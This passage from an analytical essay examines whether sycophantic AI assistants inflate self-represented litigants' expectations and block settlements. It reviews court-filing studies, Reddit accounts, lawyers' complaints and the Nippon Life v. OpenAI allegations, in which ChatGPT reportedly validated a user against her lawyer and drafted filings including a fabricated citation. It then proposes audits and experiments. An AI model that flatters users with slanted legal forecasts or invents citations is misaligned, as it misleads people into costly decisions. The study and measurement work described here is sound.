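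State and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation in the United States, and the $12,000 kitchen dispute would almost certainly go to one of them. To reach a federal court, it would have to raise a question of federal law, or involve parties from different states and more than $75,000.

### Signs of AI drafting

Court records don't show who used AI, so Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of it in the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. All were civil rights complaints or claims under various other statutes, the two categories in which self-representation had grown most. The measure combines three features common in AI-written prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile.

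Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the useful figure is the increase over the earlier level. This was 13.9% for complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3% for those on standard court forms, which leave less room for an assistant's prose. The three features also began to appear together more often. Complaints scored high on all three about 1.3 times as often as they would have if the features were unrelated before ChatGPT, and 2.6 times as often afterwards. This is more convincing evidence than the fact that the share of flagged complaints rose in step with the number of ChatGPT users, because almost anything that grew steadily over those years would have done the same.

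The measure can still misclassify individual complaints. It may flag a careful writer whose sentences are uniform, and it will miss someone who asked an assistant whether they had a case, believed the answer and then wrote the complaint alone. Missing such people is the more serious error here, because a sycophantic assistant does harm through its advice, regardless of who drafts the complaint.

Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not test the detector on legal text, and that such tools often wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. Both concerns are fair, but a detector that often wrongly flagged human legal writing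 should have flagged more than one complaint from before 2023.

### Dismissals and unfinished cases

Cohen-Sasson compared what happened to flagged and unflagged complaints that plaintiffs had written freely after ChatGPT's release.

| Outcome | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

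The first two rows cover 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged complaints, and the differences in them are unlikely to be due to chance. The last row is much less informative, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment and plaintiffs won about three of them. It shows no advantage from AI drafting, but a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

The flagged complaints looked more professional, typically with 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. A federal complaint has to set out facts that make the claim plausible, and extra citations do little to help with that, but a plaintiff might take them as a sign of a strong case.

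The sample includes only closed cases, which could exaggerate the difference in dismissals. Flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are probably newer on average, and recent cases that have already closed must have ended quickly. Suppose judges dismiss half of all complaints within six months, and the other half take two years to end another way. By the end of 2025, every case filed in early 2023 has closed, half of them by dismissal. Of the cases filed in early 2025, only the dismissed half has closed, so the dismissal rate among closed cases is 100%. If a larger share of complaints were AI-written in 2025 than in 2023, AI would appear to increase dismissals even if it had no effect.

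Plaintiffs who draft with AI may also differ from those who don't. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the unflagged ones, and newcomers may make more procedural mistakes. Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the dismissals. The paper suggests that sycophancy might contribute by making a weak claim seem viable to the plaintiff, but the study could not test this.

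### Settlements in the federal courts

Cohen-Sasson's figures for dismissals exclude settlements, and the paper reports no settlement rate. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Shah and Levy found that about 20% of cases involving self-represented litigants settled before AI tools became common and about 23% afterwards. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63%, and self-represented litigants won fewer than 1% of cases in both periods.

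This is some evidence against the idea that assistants are preventing settlements on a large scale. If they had widened the gap between the two sides' expectations in most cases and nothing else had changed, the settlement rate should have fallen.

But the mix of cases has changed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 cases used to settle. Assistants then make some plaintiffs more stubborn, and only 15 of those 100 settle. Meanwhile, another 80 people sue who would not have sued before, and 26 of them settle because the defendant would rather pay a little than fight. The overall settlement rate rises to 41 out of 180, or about 23%, even though assistants prevented a quarter of the original settlements. These figures are invented, but they match the real rates and a realistic increase in filings.

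Defendants may also have more reason to pay. By mid-2025, the average case with a self-represented party generated 23.3 docket entries (records of filings, orders and other steps in the case) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. If the extra paperwork raised the delivery firm owner's expected trial costs from $15,000 to $20,000, he would pay $5,000 more to settle with the cyclist. An assistant could therefore make the cyclist too optimistic and the two could still settle, but the owner would pay more.

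Delayed settlements would also be hard to detect. Shah and Levy's main results on outcomes cover only cases that closed within 180 days of filing, which avoids unfinished cases but leaves out slow ones. In Vasserman and Yildiz's model, optimistic parties often settle shortly before trial, and trials usually come much later than 180 days after filing. Court records also omit disputes that settle before anyone sues.

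### What Reddit users report

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 first-hand accounts of using AI for a real legal matter. The accounts were drawn from 10,289 posts that contained legal terms, published on three legal forums and three AI forums on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. In 77% of the accounts, the AI drafted documents or letters. In 33%, it helped with strategy or negotiation, where a slanted forecast would probably do the most harm.

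The researchers recorded whether each user described a good or bad result from using AI. The remaining posts in each row of the table gave no clear result.

| Opponent | Posts | Favourable | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or institution | 68 | 45.6% | 2.9% |
| Person without a lawyer | 18 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Person with a lawyer | 31 | 25.8% | 6.5% |
| The state | 16 | 31.3% | 6.3% |

These percentages amount to about 53 favourable accounts and five adverse ones, a ratio of nearly 11 to 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Owens and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 20 to 1, which doesn't match their breakdown. Users did best against people without lawyers, but this group had only nine successes, compared with eight among users whose opponent had a lawyer. Disputes involving lawyers are also likely to be larger and slower, so more of them may have been unfinished when the user posted.

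Some accounts describe quick and apparently sensible resolutions. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving an AI-drafted letter that cited the relevant law. Other users said a formal letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. Such a letter changes the opponent's expectations rather than the user's, which are the concern with sycophancy. A landlord who thinks his tenant will never sue has little reason to offer her anything, but once he believes she might, settling can save him money. Owens and colleagues point out that a letter can have this effect just by looking official, so a concession does not prove that the legal argument was sound.

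People choose what to post, and a win against a landlord makes a better story than a small loss. Owens and colleagues also could not exclude promotional posts. The sample can show that people sometimes get good results with AI, but not how often.

The harm from an inflated forecast is also easy to miss, even for the person harmed. Suppose a tenant refuses a $1,500 settlement offer, spends a year on the case and wins $1,000. She may well post that ChatGPT helped her beat her landlord, and the researchers would count the recovered money as a favourable outcome. They did not record whether users had turned down an offer.

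Only 17% of users described checking the advice themselves, for instance against a legal source or another model, and about 20% asked Reddit for feedback in time to act on it. The feedback probably depended on where they posted. In the AI forums, supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones by 1.4 to 1, while the legal forums had 26 sceptical replies and four supportive ones. A post in an AI forum also received about 15 times as many replies as one in a legal forum.

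### Lawyers and their clients' expectations

Lawyers blame AI more directly for failed negotiations. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys say it has become harder to settle cases for clients who use AI. They complain that AI gives these clients unrealistic expectations and irrelevant case law, and that the clients second-guess their lawyers more often. Jennifer McCarty, an employment lawyer at Baker Donelson, told Law360 Pulse that AI can make a weak claim look stronger than it is and "generate false confidence".

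James Tyminski, who represents defendants in Ohio, described to Law360 Pulse a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believed she had written with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. His account is more persuasive than most because he had no obvious reason to praise a claim against his client. But it suggests that she lost a viable case through poor drafting, not that she refused a good offer.

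These lawyers know what their clients demanded and what the other side offered, which rarely appears in court records. But they are more likely to hear about an assistant when the client disagrees with them. If the homeowner asks ChatGPT about a $6,000 settlement and it calls the offer reasonable, she may accept it without her lawyer ever learning that she asked. Lawyers also had overconfident clients before AI, and some such clients may now be quoting a chatbot to support views they already held.

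Lawyers also have a stake in the matter. Clients who question their advice take up more of their time, and clients who can manage without them pay no fees. A lawyer paid a share of the recovery may also want to settle when the client would do better to wait, as with the owner's $40,000 offer to the cyclist. An assistant that told her to refuse that offer would be giving sound advice, at least if she could bear the risk, but her lawyer might well call her unrealistic.

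An assistant can also help someone whom lawyers won't represent. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, told Law360 Pulse that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before he and his son used AI to sue four universities for racial discrimination in admissions. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. When opposing lawyers threatened to seek their legal fees from him, Zhong said, AI "instantly called it out" and helped him push back. Partly defeating the motion shows that at least some of the claims deserved a hearing, but it doesn't show whether the AI's advice saved him from a bluff or led him to ignore a real risk.

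### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

One of the first lawsuits to blame an AI company for a user's litigation concerns a settlement that the user later tried to undo. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a dispute with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America over long-term disability benefits. She signed a release giving up her claim, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring the same claim again.

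According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, Nippon alleges that a year after the settlement, Dela Torre asked her lawyer to reopen the case. He refused, explaining that she had signed a release. She allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT said yes. Nippon says she then dismissed her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the settlement.

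A judge rejected the attempt in February 2025, according to PYMNTS. Dela Torre then added Nippon as a defendant in a separate lawsuit she had brought against two other companies. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports Nippon's allegation that ChatGPT wrote a subpoena and more than 60 filings in the two cases. The filings allegedly included a fabricated citation and unsupported accusations against one of Nippon's lawyers.

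Nippon sued OpenAI in early 2026. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon alleges that ChatGPT pushed Dela Torre to breach the settlement and file dozens of pointless motions. It accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, interfering with the settlement and helping her abuse the legal process. It also claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking so that the company could collect training data.

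OpenAI first replied that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI*. In May 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI argued ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had every right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. Nippon answered that a company is responsible for its products, and that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish's article appeared. A ruling on OpenAI's motion would decide whether the law permits such claims but would not establish whether Nippon's account is true.

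If the account is true, the reply about gaslighting looks like social sycophancy. Dela Torre had asked about her lawyer's behaviour, not her chances of reopening the case. Anthropic found unusually high rates of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. The answer allegedly led her to dismiss the one adviser who had told her she had no case.

But a single answer can't establish that ChatGPT tailored its response to what she wanted to hear. It might have given the same answer to a neutral user who uploaded the same letter, and Stanford Law School proposes a test that compares the two. Dela Torre was also unhappy with the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT, since she had already asked her lawyer to reopen it. Without ChatGPT, she might have looked for another lawyer or filed a motion herself. She would probably have filed far fewer documents without an assistant, but ChatGPT could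 have had that effect just by making drafting easier, even if it had never flattered her.

The parties had settled a year earlier, apparently with lawyers' help, so the case isn't an example of a failed negotiation. But it suggests another way assistants could make agreement harder. Defendants pay to settle partly to end the dispute. If the owner of the delivery firm expected to spend another $5,000 resisting attempts to reopen the case, the most he would pay the cyclist would fall from $60,000 to $55,000, and the settlement range would narrow from $15,000 to $10,000. One unusual lawsuit can't show whether defendants have begun to think this way.

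### Other explanations for the surge

Economic hardship might explain some of the growth in self-representation, but two findings weigh against it. Georgetown Law points out that US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But those people are defendants, and Shah and Levy found that the growth was almost entirely among plaintiffs. The new plaintiffs also don't seem to be especially poor. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

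Georgetown Law also suggests that people had to bring their own cases because federal agencies stopped bringing them. By October 2025, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. This could explain part of the large increase in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year, before the change of government.

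Local events mattered in some places. In Vermont, filings by self-represented litigants jumped from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year, and The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that nearly all the growth came from petitions against the federal immigration service. Shah and Levy found that excluding Vermont made no real difference to their results. All but six states had more self-represented filings in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, which is hard to explain by local events.

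AI therefore probably contributed to the surge, but it could have done so simply by making lawsuits cheaper. Shah and Levy's model compares the cost of a lawyer with the benefits. A litigant hires one if

lawyer's fee ≤ improvement in the expected result + value of the effort saved

When an assistant can draft documents, hiring a lawyer saves people less effort, so more of them represent themselves. The effect should be largest in the kinds of case where many people already did so, because more people in those cases were close to undecided about hiring a lawyer. Consistent with this, Shah and Levy found that self-representation rose sharply in areas such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in areas such as patents and product liability.

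Sycophancy could produce a similar pattern, because a plaintiff who expects to win anyway sees less benefit in hiring a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that AI removes two filters on weak cases: the work of writing a complaint, and the lawyer who might have warned the plaintiff that her case was weak. The federal data can't separate these two effects, because losing either filter would bring more weak claims to court and lead to more dismissals.

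The cyclist's case suggests that cheaper drafting alone could explain much of the increase. If an assistant reduces her trial costs from $15,000 to $2,000, the chance of winning she needs to justify suing falls from 15% to 2%. Someone with a 10% chance would then sue even if the assistant told her the exact odds. Overstating the odds by ten points would add few plaintiffs, since almost anyone with a claim would already have reason to sue.

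The optimism would matter more once the owner made an offer. With her costs that low, the two of them can settle only if their estimates differ by no more than 17 points. If they started 10 points apart and an assistant raised her estimate by another 10, there would be no settlement both would accept.

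## Measuring the harm: definitions, predictions and a decisive experiment

A study that followed people from an assistant's answer to a settlement or an impasse would need precise measures of harm and falsifiable predictions. Nobody has yet tested the measures, predictions and designs proposed below.

### Five measures

The role gap concerns the assistant alone:

role gap = estimate of the plaintiff's chance when the plaintiff asks − estimate when the defendant asks

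Suppose an assistant with the complete file puts the cyclist's chances at 58% when she asks and at 46% when the owner of the delivery firm asks. The role gap is 12 points, which on a $100,000 claim is worth $12,000, or two-fifths of the $30,000 the two would together save by settling.

Stanford Law School proposes a test that first varies only what the user seems to want. Researchers then change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the user signed a release, and the answer should change. This second step is needed because an assistant that told every user their chances were 50% would have no role gap but would be useless. The test also compares the authorities that the assistant cites and how it treats unfavourable law, so it could detect a one-sided reply even if the stated odds were fair.

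The change in a user's win estimate shows whether the advice had any effect:

shift = user's estimate of their own chance after advice − estimate before

If the cyclist goes from 60% to 66% and the owner goes from 55% to 59%, their shifts are 6 and 4 points, and the expectation gap widens from 15 points to 25. The harm is the average shift with a slanted assistant minus the average shift with a balanced one. This comparison is needed because good advice also changes people's minds, and even a slanted answer can make a user more realistic, though less so than honest advice would.

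Calibration requires cases with known results. Two formulas are useful:

calibration error = average forecast − share of cases won

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss

If an assistant gives ten plaintiffs a 70% chance and five of them win, its calibration error is 20 points. Its Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. An assistant can be good at telling strong cases from weak ones and still give misleading odds. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested four models on forecasting whether cancer drug trials would run to completion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked the trials much better than chance, but it answered 0 or 100 for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 for a constant forecast at the average completion rate.

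The loss of settlement range converts a wider gap into money:

range = combined trial costs − expectation gap × sum at stake

loss of range = range with balanced advice − range with slanted advice

When the gap between the cyclist and the owner widens from 15 points to 25, their settlement range shrinks from $15,000 to $5,000. At 35 points the formula gives −$5,000, so no settlement suits both, because the least one would accept is $5,000 more than the most the other would pay. Researchers can also ask each party directly for these limits. The answers would reveal an assistant that made an offer feel insulting without changing anyone's forecast.

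The last measure is the loss from refusing an offer that was better than the eventual result. For a plaintiff it is

loss = offer refused − (award − further costs)

and for a defendant it is the award plus further costs, minus the demand refused. Suppose the cyclist refuses $45,000 and goes to trial, which costs her $15,000. If the court awards her nothing, her loss is $60,000. If it awards her $100,000, the loss is −$40,000, because refusing has paid off. At even odds the average loss is $10,000. Counting only the refusals that turned out badly would triple that figure to $30,000 and treat bad luck as bad judgment, which is the main weakness of the error rates that Kiser and colleagues reported. Averages should therefore include the negative losses.

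### When a failed settlement is a harm

A failure to settle counts as a harm of sycophancy if both parties, with accurate forecasts, would have preferred some settlement to a trial and would have reached one with balanced advice. This definition excludes cases in which a party knows the odds and still wants a judge to decide, whether for vindication or to set a precedent.

Some legal scholars doubt that settlement is the better outcome. In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) compared it to plea bargaining, in which consent is often coerced and justice may not be done. He objected to treating every lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours, and named four kinds of case that call for a judgment: cases where one party is much richer, where nobody clearly has authority to consent for a group or organization, where a court must supervise afterwards, and where the law needs an authoritative interpretation.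 For example, the parties to a school desegregation suit might settle it peacefully without achieving racial equality.

Fiss also argued that settlements underpay poorer parties. They may be less able to gather and analyse the information needed to predict the outcome, they may need the money at once, and they may be unable to finance a trial. If the cyclist has an even chance of winning $100,000, her claim is worth $50,000 on average, but an owner who knows that a trial would cost her $15,000 can deduct that amount and offer $35,000, even though no trial takes place. A judge can offset such inequalities a little, for instance by asking questions that a poorly prepared party has missed, but nobody does so in a private bargain.

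Moffitt (2009), in *Three Things To Be Against ("Settlement" Not Included)*, replied that settlement and litigation depend on each other. Court decisions clarify the rules people bargain under, and courts enforce the agreements they reach. Moffitt would judge both processes by whether they deal with imbalances of power, limit conflicts of interest between parties and their representatives, and keep the courts accessible. By these standards, both currently fall short.

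Even if Fiss is right, a false forecast doesn't help. A slanted assistant doesn't pick out the cases that need a judgment. It would have the most effect on evenly balanced disputes, keeping them from settling, and many of these, like the quarrel over the worktops, would set no useful precedent. People who do want a precedent need to know their odds, because a weak test case can produce a ruling against the people it was meant to help. A flattering prediction also doesn't help a poorer party judge the likely outcome. It might make them hold out for more, which could offset some of the underpayment, but if the opponent refuses to pay, the poorer party is less able to afford the trial.

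Accurate forecasts can increase settlement and help the weaker side. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) describes an experiment run with Mexico City's labour court, where dismissed workers sue for severance pay. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 100%. The researchers gave randomly chosen parties a personalized prediction based on 5,000 concluded cases. In the first phase, this increased settlements on the day by 75%, and the typical plaintiff ended up better off. In a later phase, dismissed workers received predictions before they had hired a lawyer. Two months later, they were 7% less likely than others to report going short of food or being unable to pay for basic services. Early settlement may be unusually valuable in that court, because more than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing.

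### Predictions that could fail

If slanted forecasts prevent settlements, impasse should be most common when both parties have a slanted assistant. Slanted assistants should also increase impasse more when a trial costs little compared with the sum at stake. The table extends the earlier illustration to four levels of trial costs. As before, the gap between the parties' estimates has a standard deviation of 15 points, and each slanted assistant widens it by 10 points.

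| Trial costs as a share of the stakes | Impasse with no slant | One slanted assistant | Two slanted assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 30% | 2% | 9% | 25% |
| 15% | 16% | 37% | 63% |
| 5% | 37% | 63% | 84% |

Two assistants add 23 percentage points to the impasse rate when costs are 30% of the stakes, and 47 points when they are 15%. The increase stops growing at very low costs because many of those pairs would have failed to settle anyway. The prediction about costs is the more likely of the two to be wrong, since Loewenstein and colleagues varied legal costs in the accident case and found no significant effect on settlement.

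Ambiguous evidence should also make a slant more harmful. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that a user's mildly worded objection had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model was nearly undecided than when it was certain. But in the most affected models, questions on which the model was certain still accounted for about half of the total effect, so a clear case offers only partial protection.

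Real cases give some support to the idea that uncertainty makes agreement harder. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) used the filings in 102,721 US cases to forecast whether each would be won, lost or settled. About a quarter of the most predictable cases settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third among the least predictable cases. The parties in the least predictable cases may disagree too much to settle, as Priest and Klein's model implies. However, part of the pattern follows from how the study measures uncertainty, because a completely uncertain forecast gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. Moffitt mentions that a few economists expect clear legal rights to make settlement less likely, though this does not match Moffitt's own experience of mediation.

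If only one party has a slanted assistant, that party should sometimes get better terms, because a more optimistic bargainer holds out for more. In the trading games of *Choose Your Agent*, people who used an AI adviser accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, compared with 49.8% for people who had access to the adviser but ignored it. People chose whether to use it, so the users may already have been tougher bargainers. A fair test has to count every pair, including those that don't settle. If an assistant got its users an extra $5,000 in half of their disputes and caused an impasse in the rest, a researcher who examined only the settlements would miss the impasses and overrate the assistant.

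Users who discount the slant should show little effect. Researchers could identify them by asking each participant, after the chat, what they think the same assistant told their opponent about the opponent's chances. If the cyclist is told her chances are 70% and guesses that the owner was also told 70% about his own, she has noticed the slant. If she guesses 30%, she is treating the forecast as neutral, and her estimate should move further. If litigants discount only the usual amount of slant, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest users do, a standard assistant might do little harm, while a more sycophantic one might prevent settlements.

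### A proposed experiment with the accident case

The accident case suits such a test because its bargaining rules are simple and earlier experiments provide a baseline. Researchers would randomly assign pairs to no assistant, a standard one, a more sycophantic one or a balanced one. In some pairs both people would have the assistant, and in others only the plaintiff or only the defendant would. Treating one-sided use as a single group for each assistant gives seven groups in all. Each session would have five steps:

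1. Both participants learn their roles and read the file.
2. Each privately writes down a forecast of the judge's award, a fair settlement, and the least they would accept or the most they would pay.
3. Those with an assistant discuss the case with it for ten minutes. The others reread the file for the same length of time.
4. Everyone answers the questions again and rates how far they feel in the right.
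5. The pair bargains under the original rules.

The assistant would have the complete file, so a participant's one-sided account could not explain a slanted answer. Because it would be allowed to use only facts and arguments from the file, any difference between the three versions would come from what they selected and emphasized, not from invented evidence.

Researchers would have to check the three versions before recruiting participants. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration supported the user's leaning, about twice the difference for their standard chatbot. For a balanced assistant, both this difference and the role gap should be close to zero. The balanced assistant should present the case against the user as fully as the case for them, but without scolding, so that the experiment doesn't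 repeat Cheng and colleagues' comparison of approval with criticism.

Asking for a forecast before the chat could weaken the assistant's effect, because people may stick to a figure they have written down. Half of the pairs in each group should skip this early forecast. Comparing their later forecasts and settlement rates with those of the other pairs would show whether asking early made a difference.

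The original award of $30,560 also appears in published papers, so a current model might recognize the case and give both sides the right answer from memory. The researchers would need to change the names and some of the facts, ask a new judge for an award, and test whether the assistant still recognized the case. They should also turn off its web search.

A known award makes the loss from refusing an offer easy to calculate. With the original award, a plaintiff who could have settled for $35,000 in the first round but reached an impasse would receive $30,560 less $25,000 in fees, or $5,560. The refusal would have cost the plaintiff $29,440. But measuring how well calibrated someone is requires many cases.

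A second experiment could test the predictions about costs and ambiguity. It would lower the fee from $5,000 to $1,000 a round for some pairs, and give others a version of the file with one decisive piece of evidence, such as a video of the collision.

### How many pairs it would take

In the 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, 65% of the pairs who had not listed their weaknesses settled. For slanted assistants to reduce this to 50%, each would have to move its user's forecast by about $4,000, based on the earlier rough estimate from that study.

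Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test. The number of pairs needed in each group is then approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and 80% targets. The products measure how much settlement rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the squared effect. A slightly more exact formula gives 170.

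Detecting smaller effects would require far more people. A fall from 65% to 55% would take 376 pairs per group to detect, and a fall from 65% to 60% would take 1,471.

With 170 pairs in each of the seven groups, the experiment would need 1,190 pairs, or 2,380 people. Yang and Nyarko's whole experiment had 344 people negotiate, about enough for one group. A smaller first stage could use only the four groups in which both sides have the same kind of assistant or neither has one, which would need 1,360 people. That is comparable in size to Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, although pairs who must bargain at the same time are harder to organize than people working alone.

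The researchers should name their main comparisons in advance. Comparing the more sycophantic assistant with the balanced one would isolate the effect of the slant. Comparing the standard assistant with no assistant would show whether ordinary use does harm overall. Testing both would require a stricter significance threshold of 2.5% each, which raises the required sample to 206 pairs per group.

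The 65% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 26 pairs. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 47% and 83%, and the changes to the file could shift it too. A pilot without assistants would establish the starting rate before the researchers fixed the final sample.

### A proposed audit on decided cases

Researchers should test the models alone first, because this is much cheaper than recruiting pairs. For each decided case, they would give an assistant the claim and the defence and ask for the plaintiff's chance of winning, posing about ten times each as the plaintiff, the defendant and a mediator. They would calculate the role gap from the assistant's answers, and the calibration error by comparing its answers to the mediator with the court's decisions. If role gaps varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers could use 200 cases to estimate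 the average gap to within about 3 points.

If a model's training data included who won a dispute, the model could give both sides the same correct answer and look both impartial and well calibrated, which could ruin the audit. Fezzi gave four models descriptions of 675 cancer trials without titles or registration numbers, and they supplied the exact registration number for 43 to 69% of the trials. GPT-5.5's score for telling completed trials from stopped ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.84 to 0.65 for trials whose outcomes became final after its training data ended.

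Fezzi's remedies would also apply to lawsuits. Researchers would use cases decided after the model's training cutoff, ask the model to name each case, and exclude any it identified. They could also compare models with different cutoffs. If a newer model's advantage were largest on cases decided between the two cutoffs, which only its training data could include, memorization would be the likely reason.

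The documents can also reveal the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims in UK employment tribunals, using summaries drawn from the published judgments. Judges write the judgments after deciding the case, and phrases such as "respondents failed to" hint at who won. A simple model that used only 200 such phrases outperformed law PhD students who had read the summaries. When the researchers removed the phrases and retrained their model on the remaining text, its accuracy barely fell, so a case can still be usable after such clues are masked. Masking may miss some clues, however. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) masked the names of outcomes in court decisions but acknowledges that clues remained in the structure of the text.

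Documents filed before the decision are safer. Lera and colleagues used only these, and their results help show how confident an assistant should be. Their model predicted the right outcome for 61% of filings, while always guessing a settlement would have been right for 45%. When the model put the chance of a win or a loss above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it was that confident for only about one filing in twenty. An assistant that regularly tells litigants they have a 90% chance of winning is therefore probably overconfident.

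Zhang and colleagues' DLawBench cases could serve as practice material, but someone would have to write the opponent's account, and models may have memorized the published opinions the cases come from.

The role gap could be negligible, as was the effect of presenting a situation as the user's own in Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios. The audit should test the assistants through both their public websites and their developer interfaces, because Klem and Peters found large differences between the two.

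### A proposed study in small-claims mediation

Small-claims mediation in England and Wales offers a large supply of people who, unlike laboratory participants, have been angry with each other for months. According to Sackman (2026), in *Small Claims*, a minister's answer to Parliament, parties to county court claims under £10,000 have had to attend a free one-hour mediation appointment since 2024. Mediators held 56,268 sessions between August 2024 and August 2025, and 19,536 cases settled, or about 35%, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Many of the parties have no lawyer. An earlier evaluation by HMCTS, the courts service, covered online claims of £500 to £10,000 that people had brought without one.

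Before each session, both parties would state their chances of winning, the award they expected, and whether they had consulted an assistant. Those who had could share the conversation. The researchers could see whether the expectation gap was wider when both sides had consulted an assistant than when neither had. This comparison could not show that assistants had widened the gap, since combative people may be more likely to consult one.

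A randomized trial could test whether sycophantic assistants make disputes harder to settle. It would be unethical to give real litigants a deliberately slanted assistant, so the researchers would offer a balanced one to both parties in a random half of the cases. To detect a rise in settlements from 35% to 40%, they would need 1,471 cases in each group, or 2,942 in total, which is about 5% of a year's mediations. If people's usual assistants are inflating their hopes, the balanced assistant should help most in cases where both parties had already consulted one. It might also help by explaining the law, so the researchers would need to check whether it had brought the two parties' forecasts closer together.

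The Mexican experiment suggests giving the advice directly to the parties. Sadka and colleagues found that their predictions increased settlement only when the worker was present to receive them, apparently because lawyers did not pass them on. With the parties' consent, researchers could also record mediation offers and follow unsettled claims to judgment to measure calibration and the loss from refused offers among real litigants.

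### Results that would refute the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that an assistant's slant makes users overestimate their chances enough to prevent settlements. Each study could refute part of it. If the audit found that forecasts for evenly balanced cases differed by less than 2 or 3 points depending on the user's role, the assistants would not be slanting their forecasts enough to matter in most disputes. They could still mislead users who told them only half the story, as an impartial adviser could.

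If the more sycophantic assistant clearly had a role gap but its users' forecasts were no further apart than those of the balanced assistant's users, the users would be discounting its advice. If it widened the expectation gap but as many pairs settled as with the balanced assistant, the economic theory would be wrong about what prevents agreement, at least in this setting.

A statistically insignificant result would not rule out harm. With 170 pairs per group, even identical settlement rates would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 10 percentage points in either direction. If the assistants had no effect, the study would need about 360 pairs per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall that large. The researchers should decide in advance how small an effect they would treat as unimportant.

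Ordinary assistants might also lead to more settlements than no assistant, as Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest. This would refute the claim that today's assistants make impasse more common, even if balanced ones would do better still. If settlements fell but nobody's forecast changed, the assistants would still be causing harm, though the hypothesis about beliefs would be wrong. The ratings of fairness and of feeling in the right would then be the first place to look for the cause.

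## Remedies and the evidence for each

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce sycophancy, but most of the tests checked only whether a model's answers changed. A remedy that makes a model less sycophantic may still leave its users as hopeful about their prospects as before.

### What users can do

A user can ask an assistant for the weaknesses of their own case. Listing weaknesses almost eliminated impasse among the MBA students in the accident case, but those students had to find the weaknesses themselves. Reading an assistant's list takes less thought and may persuade the user less.

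Asking for criticism can also make an assistant harsher without making it more accurate. In an early version of ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence to Reddit posts asking for direct advice, "even if critical". On average, eight older models then wrongly cleared 27% of the writers whom Reddit users had blamed, down from 44%. But they wrongly blamed 42% of the writers who had done nothing wrong, up from 25%, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. (The averages count two models at their original rates because no remedy improved them.)

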